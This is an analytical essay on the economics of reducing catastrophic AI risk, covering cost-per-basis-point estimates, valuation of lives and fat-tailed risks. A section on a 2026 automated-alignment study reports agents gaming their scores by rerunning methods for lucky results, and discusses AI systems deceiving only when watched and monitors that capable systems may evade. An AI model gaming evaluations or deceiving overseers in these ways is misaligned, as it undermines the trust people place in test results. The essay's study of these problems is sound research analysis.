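**tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources**

**neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ dollars spent**

The middle terms cancel, leaving benefit divided by dollars. Suppose loss of control carries a risk of 100 basis points and the world spends $500 million on reducing it. Solving 1% of the problem removes one basis point, and an extra $5 million increases resources by 1%. If each 1% increase in resources solves 0.05% of the problem, the extra $5 million removes 0.05 basis points, at a cost of $100 million per basis point.

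A smaller risk of 20 basis points might have the same tractability but only $10 million of existing spending. Solving 1% of it would remove only a fifth of a basis point, but increasing resources by 1% would take only $100,000. The cost is $10 million per basis point. The next dollar is better spent on the smaller risk because it is a fifth as important but 50 times as neglected.

Using the exact definitions helps avoid double counting. Without them, someone might call a problem intractable because it has already received a lot of money, then mark it down again for not being neglected. In the formula, neglectedness accounts for past spending, while tractability is the effect of a given percentage increase in spending.

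Denkenberger and colleagues object that the framework can't be applied directly to single measures, because any risk has many possible measures against it. They judged AI the more important problem and resilient foods the more neglected, and noted that similar tractability would imply similar cost-effectiveness. But in their detailed model, resilient foods were more cost-effective by the wide margins given above. A crowded field can also contain a very cheap measure that nobody has funded. The framework helps funders decide where to look, but to choose a measure they still need to estimate each step from the money spent to the reduction in risk.

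### Weighting the scenarios

A measure can be very effective in one future and useless in another. Checking the customers of a biological design tool helps if attackers depend on commercial systems, but does little if equally capable tools are free to download. The overall effect is a weighted sum:

**fall in risk = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × fall in risk in that scenario**

Suppose there is a 60% chance that commercial systems remain necessary. If the checks would lower the chance of catastrophe by 30 basis points in that case but by only 2 otherwise, they lower it by 18.8 basis points overall. An analyst who considers only the scenario the measure was designed for would estimate 30.

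Some people conclude that safety work should aim at scenarios of medium difficulty, where success is neither almost certain nor almost impossible. Their argument uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). For example, work that adds 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.65.

| Chance of success before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance of success after | Gain in percentage points |
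|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.034 | 3.3% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.65 | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 98% | 49 | 81 | 98.8% | 0.8 |

The same effort lowers the chance of catastrophe nearly ten times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 2%. Many ordinary contests follow this pattern. For example, a little extra campaigning can decide a close election but rarely saves a candidate who is 30 points behind.

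The advice is a rule of thumb, because the gain must be multiplied by the probability of the scenario. If the 2% scenario is more than about ten times as likely as the 50% one, work aimed at the harder scenario does more good. The size of the push may also differ between scenarios. If nearly everyone works on middling scenarios, a newcomer may find easier progress in a neglected hard one. But a monitoring method that depends on AI systems not noticing it might add nothing in a scenario where they are much more capable than their overseers.

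An overall 50% chance of success can also reflect uncertainty about whether a problem is easy or very hard, rather than middling difficulty. Suppose a researcher thinks controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of success, or very hard, with a 1% chance. The overall chance is 50%, but the same push adds only 0.4 percentage points in the easy case and 0.6 in the hard one. The average gain is about 0.5 points, compared with 12.2 for a problem of middling difficulty with a 50% chance of success. Following the advice therefore requires estimating how likely the problem is to be of middling difficulty, which a single overall probability cannot show.

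### Published estimates

Most of the published estimates discussed here predate 2025, so they are better evidence about methods than about current prices. They also differ enormously from one another.

Denkenberger and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a value for each uncertain input from a set range, calculating the result, and repeating this up to 32,000 times to get a distribution of results. For AI safety, they estimated existential risk from AI in two ways, which average about 5%. They assumed that around 500 researchers would be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrived, and that doubling the total work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. They allowed for diminishing returns and for each new researcher drawing in others, and put the cost of a career at $6 million.

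Multiplying these averages gives roughly a tenth of a basis point per career, or about $60 million per basis point. The simulated results varied widely, from the equivalent of $10 million to $5 billion per basis point. One reason is that the 3% figure for doubling the work could vary from 0.1% to 10%. That figure represents nearly every step from research to safety, and no data exist to narrow it.

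The food side of the model was run with two sets of inputs, one that included a survey of researchers on global catastrophes and one from Sandberg. Resilient foods beat AI safety with 84% confidence in the survey version and 93% in Sandberg's, even for the hundred-millionth dollar. But only 8 of the 32 researchers invited to the survey replied, and two of those 8 had co-written the paper. The inputs also differed greatly. On average, the survey respondents thought that a catastrophe cutting world food production by about 10% would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 13%, while Sandberg's figure was 0.03%.

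The confidence levels describe how often one option came out ahead within the model, not the probability that resilient foods are really the better investment. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge this and say that uncertainty about the theory outweighs the uncertainty inside the model. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues used a companion model in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* to compare AI safety with preparing for a collapse of industry. They were only 50–88% confident that the preparation was more cost-effective, and they thought AI safety deserved more money in total.

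*Thresholds* estimates the cost of reducing existential risk from totals for the whole AI safety field. It assumes that the field's work has reduced the risk by 0.01–2% in total, and that the field has 300 to 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000–150,000 a year and have worked for 3 to 7 years on average. This gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. The method doesn't require imagining one researcher preventing a catastrophe, but it gives the average cost of past work, which may be much lower than the cost of the next basis point. It also counts only benefits, though *Thresholds* acknowledges that the safety community may have done harm by drawing investors' attention to how powerful AI could become.

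*Microdooms* offers three models, all of which assume that existential risk from AI exceeds 20%. Besides the logarithmic model, there is a linear one in which each extra career removes a tenth of a basis point of risk. The third assumes that 350 people have already removed 10 percentage points of risk, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. In that model, the average career removes 2.9 basis points and the median career only 0.3. A funder who cannot tell in advance who will be exceptional can use the average, but the median is more relevant to someone planning an ordinary career.

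| Source | Method | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Denkenberger and colleagues | simulation of the effect of one more AI safety researcher | $10 million to $5 billion |
| *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* | total cost of the field divided by its assumed effect | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | three models of a career, priced here at $6 million each | about $2 million, $12 million and $60 million |

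The overlap between these ranges is weak evidence that any of them is right, because all three sources had to guess how much risk the field removes. Simple mistakes can also matter. *Thresholds* reports an illustration from the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which $8–20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%, and converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so those inputs give $133–333 million per basis point, about 83 times as much.

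Some figures quoted alongside these are closer to what a basis point of risk reduction would be worth than to what it costs. *Thresholds* cites one from Open Philanthropy that implies $20 billion per basis point. The essay compares the difference to headphones that its author would pay $6,000 for but can buy for under $500. A funder who used the $20 billion figure as a guide to prices would accept very poor grants.

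The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, compared programmes that bring people into the field by the number of quality-adjusted research years they produce. One such year is a year's work by an average machine-learning researcher on a topic of standard relevance. The organisation estimated that a $110,000 workshop produced 360 of these years and a $350,000 student group produced 50. These estimates are easier to check than risk reductions in basis points, since an organiser can find out how many participants went on to do research. But the unit doesn't count the work of politicians or lobbyists, and someone still has to estimate how much a research year lowers the risk.

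The rankings also depend on when research is most useful. The Center assumed that research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, so about six years of research done eight years from now would be worth as much as one year done today. A lower rate would favour students over established researchers. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which presents part of this work, states that most assumptions were entered second-hand after "a short moment of thought". The models help identify which assumptions matter, but they are a weak basis for choosing between programmes with similar scores.

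Other approaches don't estimate each step in the chain separately. The economist Charles Jones summarises the effectiveness of safety spending in a single parameter, and the Delphi experts judged all the steps together when they made their estimates under "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

### Evidence from tests

Experiments can replace some of the guesses. A fellowship could test whether it changes careers by comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed, as *Thresholds* suggests. Technical researchers can test whether a safety method improves a model's behaviour, but it is difficult to estimate how much that improvement lowers catastrophic risk.

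*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides unusually good evidence about the early links. Automated researchers running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and seeking power. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test cases). A method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

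The best methods improved all ten behaviours. They also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In conversations that another AI system designed to provoke bad behaviour, the improvement held for almost every problem. These results are much stronger evidence of better behaviour than high scores on the original benchmarks would be, because a model can do better on a test without behaving better elsewhere. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

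Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems with human submissions, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

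An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans were paid $150 an hour. In the monitoring example above, suppose automation halved the cost of the project and raised the chance of a result from 30% to 90%. The cost would fall from $83 million to about $14 million per basis point. This calculation keeps the chance of adoption at 40% and the chance of working in a real emergency at 25%. The experiment gives no reason to change the first figure and only limited reason to change the second, so cheaper research may just move the bottleneck to these later steps.

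It is especially hard to infer whether a method would work when it matters. Suppose training cuts a model's rate of deception in tests from 20% to 5%, a 75% reduction. If a catastrophe would come from the same kind of deception, the risk from deception might also fall by around 75%. If it would come from a rare, deliberate attempt to deceive by a system that knows when people are watching, the risk might not fall at all. Someone who gives the first possibility a 10% chance and the second 90% should expect a reduction of 7.5%.

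Chen and colleagues say their evaluations are "only proxies" for how models misbehave in real use. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that some dangerous failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to test. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment far slower than the study's 30-minute training runs.

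One experiment comes closer to the situation that worries people, in which developers use existing AI to make a stronger successor safe. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging, but the early version had already received some safety training, and Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that same audit.

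Good test scores can increase the risk if people trust them too much. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither humans nor AI systems notice. This is worse than an obvious failure, because developers who know they have failed can hold a system back. Suppose a new system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if released, and there is a 50% chance that its developer will release it. The overall risk is 1%. If a safety method lowers the chance of catastrophe after release to 1.5%, but good test scores make the developer certain to release it, the overall risk rises to 1.5%.

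## What a lower chance of catastrophe is worth

A funder who knows that a measure costs $60 million per basis point still has to decide whether a basis point is worth that much. Economists measure this by willingness to pay, the most that a person or society would give up for a given reduction in risk. They can observe it for ordinary dangers, because people buy smoke alarms and demand extra pay for dangerous work. Applying it to a catastrophe that could kill everyone takes more assumptions, and some of them change the answer tenfold.

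### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so economists would put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what any particular person's life is worth. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

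In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death from AI is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). People could reasonably agree to pay this much, because it protects the rest of their lives and the payment can be spread over many years. Over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output per person.

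By the same reasoning, reducing the risk by one basis point is worth $1,000 to each person, or $330 billion in total to 330 million Americans.

Jones also points to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back their economic activity so much in response that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. He grants that the comparison has many limits and that 4% was not clearly the right amount. Still, the response shows that a rich country will accept a loss of this size when it can see the danger. People may be much less willing to pay for protection against a danger that has never occurred.

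### Jones's model

In Jones's model, one representative person divides income between consumption and safety. The risk of extinction comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and safety spending lowers it. The person should keep spending until another dollar would do as much good as consumption:

**u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV**

The left side is the benefit of consuming one more dollar. On the right, −δ′(x) is the amount by which another dollar of safety spending lowers the risk, and βV is the value of future life, discounted because it comes later. Multiplying both sides by spending and rearranging gives:

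**share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = elasticity × risk × value of life**

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so $10 million equals roughly 180 years of consumption. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. Jones called spending at least this share of GDP "likely optimal" in the January 2025 draft, but wrote only that it "could be optimal" in the March draft.

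The full model needs an assumption about how well safety spending works. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. In the March draft, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. If instead spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9%.

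These figures exclude the value of future generations. When Jones adds one future generation the size of today's population, and counts each life in it as worth twice the remaining life of an average American today, the best share rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and exactly zero in 33.1%. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

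### When the best amount is zero

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar buys less safety than it is worth as consumption. Jones gives an approximate test for this:

**effectiveness × years of spending × value of the lives at stake < 1**

Effectiveness here means the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. Jones measures the value of the lives at stake in years of GDP and counts only the removable risk. In the baseline case, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

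The share of runs that give zero therefore depends on how often the simulation draws a low risk. Jones made every risk between 0% and 2% equally likely, so only one run in 20 has a risk below 0.1%. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030.

Someone unsure of even the risk's order of magnitude might instead consider it as likely to be between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%. With this kind of distribution over a range of 0.01% to 2%, half the draws would fall below 0.14%. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the draft's equation would give zero in about 60% of draws, compared with 12% under Jones's distribution. When Jones instead allowed risks of up to 10%, the average best share rose to 20.7%.

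The result thus depends heavily on the uniform distributions. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari noted the "huge uncertainty" about the inputs but thought a lack of data was no reason to abandon an important question. That is fair, as long as readers don't take "65% of runs" to mean a 65% chance that the spending is justified.

### A mismatch of units

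The more basic problem with the large figures in the March draft is that the spending costs about four times what it is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million a life.

The cause appears to be a mismatch in units of time. The draft measures income in ten-year units but the value of life in single years of consumption. Converting the value of life to ten-year units divides it by ten, and the best amount would then be zero in the baseline case and in most of the simulated runs. The 15.8% figure would be right for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% figure for a risk of 5%.

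The 1.8% figure should likewise be treated as a total for the whole period rather than a yearly amount. It is a share of one year's consumption, or about $1,000 per person. For the United States, that is $330 billion, or $33 billion a year for ten years.

Safety spending could still be worthwhile despite a corrected baseline of zero, because the model's assumptions about what money can do are also very pessimistic. US GDP is about $28 trillion, and in the model, spending all of it for a year would reduce the risk by 25 basis points. That is more than $1 trillion per basis point on average, and even the first costs around $800 billion. Published guesses for AI safety work ranged from under $2 million to $5 billion per basis point. These guesses are weak evidence, but if the true cost of the first few basis points is anywhere near that range, a government should fund those reductions at once.

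In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. If the United States spent this every year for ten years, it would need to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.03 percentage points for the spending to be worthwhile. Spending this much is far easier to defend than spending 15.8% of GDP. It would still be a huge increase, since Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing the risk of a global AI catastrophe at less than $100 million a year.

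### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Many people who worry about extinction are longtermists, who are particularly concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well. Shulman and Thornley think governments can justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes without this view. They list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and estimate that the US government could fund all of them for a decade for less than $400 billion. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

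The world will have fewer than 9 billion people during that decade, so such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of them. If Americans face the same risk as everyone else, the package saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount that total by 7% a year for ten years, since people value later benefits less and could have invested the money elsewhere. The result is $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion.

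These inputs are cautious, apart from the risk reduction. The benefit rises to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost, with a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points (which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate), a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%.

They avoid the longtermist argument mainly for political reasons. Many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. A government that accepted the premise would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would soon remove it. US agencies already have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, so extending the practice to catastrophes would be a modest reform. Citizens who care about the distant future could still pay for measures to protect it. If Americans were willing to give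 an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could shelter and later rebuild civilisation.

The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This restates the estimate without adding evidence. But the package would break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points. They use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to put the total risk at about 1.85% over the decade. If that is right, the package has to remove only about a thirtieth of the risk to break even. If the total is 0.1%, it would have to remove more than 60%, which is much harder to believe.

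### Choosing the measures

A government cannot tell which measures to buy from an argument for a large total budget. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of Shulman and Thornley's package, and nearly all the rest goes to preventing pandemics. Because they estimate a single risk reduction for the whole package, it could pass their test even if the AI work achieved nothing.

The pandemic measures may pass a cost-benefit test even without counting extreme scenarios. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than these measures would cost.

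The AI work needs its own test. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, removing a basis point of risk is worth about $65 billion to Americans, so $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself by removing about a sixth of a basis point. Useful work could easily do that, so the test is a poor way to choose between projects. Two $1 billion projects could both pass even if one removed a hundred times as much risk. To choose between them, a government also needs to know how much each costs per basis point removed.

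Jones's model has the same limitation, because it treats safety spending as a single product. He ends his slides by asking which strategies would work, and suggests slowing down to invest in safety research or focusing on narrow AI for purposes such as medicine. He also asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Developers impose a risk on everyone else without paying for it, so a tax could make them give the danger more weight while raising money to reduce it.

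### Ten million dollars or five thousand

By common estimates, some charities working in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, while a government might pay up to $10 million. The $10 million measures how much Americans value their own safety, rather than the price of saving someone else. A person can sensibly pay $1,000 for a safer car while knowing that donating the money would do more good. A government has a similar justification for spending taxpayers' money to protect those taxpayers.

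A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, wherever people live, has to use the lower figure. Shulman and Thornley's package would save 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. At their preferred risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, each life would cost $16,000. Either way, this donor should prefer the charities to the package as a whole.

The donor might still choose some AI measures. Removing one basis point from the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people saves 500,000 lives on average. Saving that many through the charities would cost $2.5 billion, so an AI measure is the better choice if it costs less than that per basis point. Published guesses of this cost for AI safety research span a range that lies mostly below $2.5 billion, but they are too uncertain to be conclusive.

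| Who pays | Assumptions | Worth of one basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, for their own safety | everyone dies; $10 million per life; no discounting | $330 billion |
| Americans, for their own safety | five-ninths die; $7 million per life; 7% discounting for ten years | about $65 billion |
| A donor who could save lives elsewhere for $5,000 each | 5 billion die | $2.5 billion |

These charities can save a life for $5,000 only up to a limited amount of funding. If governments gave them hundreds of billions of dollars, the cheapest opportunities would run out and saving another life would cost more.

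Health systems offer a standard between these extremes. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans value a year of healthy life at $100,000, the 10-basis-point reduction in risk is worth $412 billion, slightly more than the package costs. At $50,000, a threshold that US researchers often cite for medical treatments, the benefit would be half as large, and the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth. Shulman and Thornley object that this threshold has no principled basis and dates from the mid-1990s, and they believe many of the individual measures would be worth their cost even at $50,000.

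### One death and everyone's death

Economists derive the value of a statistical life from changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000, or one basis point. It is therefore reasonable to use it to value removing one basis point of risk, but harder to justify using it for larger risks. Multiplication implies that a person would pay $1 million to remove a 10% risk, but few people have that much. Each dollar a person gives up also matters more than the last, because they have less left. Jones's model accounts for this, but the calculation that gives $100,000 for a 1% risk does not.

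Dying along with everyone else may also be worse than dying alone. It makes no difference to a purely selfish person, but most people care what happens after their death, and extinction would also end their families and everything they had worked for. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. This rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today. Much of this concern would not show up in the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

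Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give an evolutionary reason for the difference. A group can survive the death of one member because others have children, but it can't recover from everyone dying at once. People may therefore accept a personal risk of death more readily than humanity should accept the same risk of extinction. They add that the few political leaders and company executives who will probably decide whether to deploy transformative AI may be even less cautious than most people.

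This suggests that the ordinary value of a statistical life is too low to use for extinction. How much to add depends on how much weight people give to the future of humanity, which we can't learn from job-market data. A funder can at least calculate whether a measure is worthwhile with and without the addition. If it is worthwhile counting only the people alive today, the funder doesn't need to decide how much to add.

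### How much risk growth could justify

Jones takes the arrival of advanced AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safe. Growiec and Prettner also ask whether the benefits of transformative AI would justify the risk. They imagine a planner who wants the highest possible human welfare and can choose between a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, and one where it grows much faster but where everyone might die at the start. The planner is indifferent when:

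**tolerable risk = 1 − (welfare without transformative AI ÷ welfare with safe transformative AI)**

The value of a lower chance of catastrophe depends most on risk aversion, meaning how strongly someone prefers a guaranteed outcome to a gamble with the same average. In this model, higher risk aversion also means that extra consumption adds less to the welfare of someone who is already rich. The table uses 30% annual growth with transformative AI and a 3% discount rate. The last column covers a different case, in which AI brings rapid growth but certain extinction at a known date.

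| Risk aversion | Highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | about 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5 because most empirical estimates are above 1. If the value is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can raise welfare. Growth then cannot add much to the lives of people who are already near that limit, while extinction would take everything from them. (One passage in their paper gives the tolerable risk as 0.0028%, a misprint for a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%.)

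How close people are to the highest possible welfare also depends on an assumption that gets much less attention. The planner assigns life no value at a minimum level of consumption, and the results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. With a risk aversion of 1.5, people then already have more than 99% of the highest possible welfare. If consumption today were only 100 times the minimum, the same formula would give a tolerable risk of about 6% instead of 0.28%, so the 0.28% figure is much less certain than it looks.

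Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to eliminate the risk. They set risk aversion to 1, because at higher values the planner would either refuse to build transformative AI or give up almost all consumption to make it safe. Faced with a 1% chance of immediate extinction, followed by a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid both. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the share is about 25%.

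The planner would pay such large sums to eliminate small risks because it is protecting a future of explosive growth. Someone who expects AI to raise growth only modestly would pay less. The figures also assume that the money guarantees safety, so they are the most the planner would pay for a perfect measure. They do not show that spending 10% of consumption on actual research would be worthwhile. Growiec and Prettner still conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". Because spending is so low, the conclusion that the world should spend more is well supported, but their model can't show how much more.

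### What slowing AI costs

If AI would bring large benefits, slowing it down sacrifices some of them, even when a government spends nothing. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of better goods and cures for diseases. A fair comparison between a pause and a research programme has to count these losses against the pause.

Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) weighs developing AI against stopping it. As Jones summarises it in his slides, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. People with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a 33% chance of extinction, but with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 they would accept 2% or less, since they would rather have more years of life than more possessions.

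This result changes if AI also halves death rates through medical progress. People with a risk aversion of 3 would then accept a 25% chance of extinction. They are selfish in this model, so they care only about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or from AI.

Growiec and Prettner reply that AI could increase other dangers, for instance by helping someone design deadly pathogens. They add that the other extinction risks AI might remove, such as asteroids and nuclear war, are far smaller than the risk from AI. But this does not answer Jones's point about disease, which kills individuals all the time without threatening the species. A planner concerned with humanity as a whole can largely ignore those deaths because new people replace those who die, but they matter to the people who would otherwise have lived longer.

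Shulman and Thornley project that 6.45% of Americans alive today will die from causes other than a catastrophe over the next decade, or about 0.65% a year. If AI would halve death rates as soon as it arrived, a one-year pause would raise the average American's chance of dying by roughly 0.32 percentage points, or 32 basis points. To break even, the pause would need to lower the risk of extinction by about that much, before counting lost income. At $330 billion per basis point, the delay would cost Americans more than $10 trillion.

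This probably overstates the harm from the delay. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, whereas extinction would also kill children, so counting years of life lost instead of deaths would lower the break-even point. New treatments also take years to test and reach patients. If AI lowered death rates by only 5%, the break-even point would be about three basis points.

The benefit of a pause depends on what changes while it lasts. If developers resumed a year later with the same methods and the same chance of disaster, people would have lost a year of benefits and gained almost nothing. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), who show that delaying adoption of a transformative technology can be best when its harms are irreversible. He also cites Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), who suggest that faster growth may sometimes be safer because it could shorten the period when humanity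 is advanced enough to face high risks but too poor to spend enough on preventing them. A delay gives researchers time to reduce the danger if most of it comes at the moment of release, but a delay that slows growth could prolong a danger that recurs every year until society can afford better protection.

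## When extreme outcomes or tiny chances dominate the calculation

Expected loss is an average, and two problems that people often confuse can make it a poor guide to decisions. The first is that the average is hard to estimate when a risk has a fat tail, because it depends on outcomes so rare that nobody has observed them. The second arises when a choice depends on a tiny chance of an enormous result. The average may then be easy to calculate, but people may reasonably doubt that they should act on it.

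### How an average becomes infinite

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a tail fat if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they become more extreme. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, points out that statisticians have no agreed definition. The standard example is a power law:

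**P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^a**

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and the exponent a determines how quickly large losses become unlikely. A loss ten times as large is 100 times less likely if a is 2, but only ten times less likely if a is 1. When a is 1, losses between $10 billion and $100 billion add as much to the average as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount again, so the average is infinite. It is also infinite for any a below 1. For a above 1, it equals m × a ÷ (a − 1).

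An average can be finite and still be almost impossible to estimate from experience. Suppose the smallest loss is $1 billion and a is 1.1. The average loss is then $11 billion, but half of that comes from losses above $1 trillion, which occur in only about one event in 2,000. A sample of 100 events would have a 95% chance of including no loss that large, and someone relying on it would probably underestimate the average badly.

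### The dismal theorem

Weitzman, an economist, argued that this problem could overwhelm the cost-benefit analysis of climate change. He also named "runaway computer systems" among the other disasters to which his argument might apply. His "dismal theorem" rests on four premises:

1. People are averse to risk however poor they become, so an extra dollar is worth more and more to them as their consumption approaches zero.
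2. Shocks multiply consumption. A shock twice as large might halve consumption twice, leaving a quarter.
3. Nobody knows how widely the shocks are spread. Analysts have to infer the spread from a limited number of observations, and nothing they knew beforehand firmly rules out a very wide one.
4. There is no known limit to how far consumption could fall.

The third premise produces the fat tail. If shocks follow a bell curve with a known spread, the chance of one more than 10 standard deviations above the mean is less than 1 in 10^23. If an analyst has to estimate the spread from three observations, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, and the chance of a shock more than 10 estimated standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 940. More data make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law with any finite amount of data.

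Weitzman derives from these premises that the amount people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future has no upper limit. With a risk aversion of 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. If the probability of a given number of halvings falls with the tenth power of that number, the probability times the value of an extra dollar is about 0.0001 after ten halvings, 0.1 after 20 and more than 100 million after 40, on an arbitrary scale. With a higher power, this product would start growing later but would still grow without limit.

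But the infinity in this example depends on strange outcomes. Ten halvings would reduce the average American's consumption to $55 a year, and 20 would reduce it to 5 cents. People would starve long before the product became large.

### Putting a limit on the loss

Weitzman therefore sets a floor under consumption, below which people die. He derives it from a number he calls λ, which resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation, or even to all life on Earth. If λ is measured in years of consumption and risk aversion is 2, his equations give a simple result for a catastrophe with probability q:

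**share of a year's consumption worth paying to avoid it = qλ ÷ (1 + qλ)**

Ordinary estimates of the value of a statistical life put λ at around 100. Weitzman thinks the figure for civilisation is presumably much higher and can be estimated to within a factor of ten at best. His example uses a λ of 1,000 and a 0.5% risk, and the other figures in the table follow from the same formula.

| λ | Worth paying to avoid a 0.5% risk | Worth paying to avoid a risk of one basis point |
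|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% of a year's consumption | 1% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 50% |

The answer is no longer infinite, but it depends on a number that nobody knows how to measure. This matters more for setting the size of a safety budget than for choosing between two measures against the same catastrophe.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, first replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that analysts should choose probability distributions more carefully, but argued that the theorem's conditions hold only in limited circumstances.

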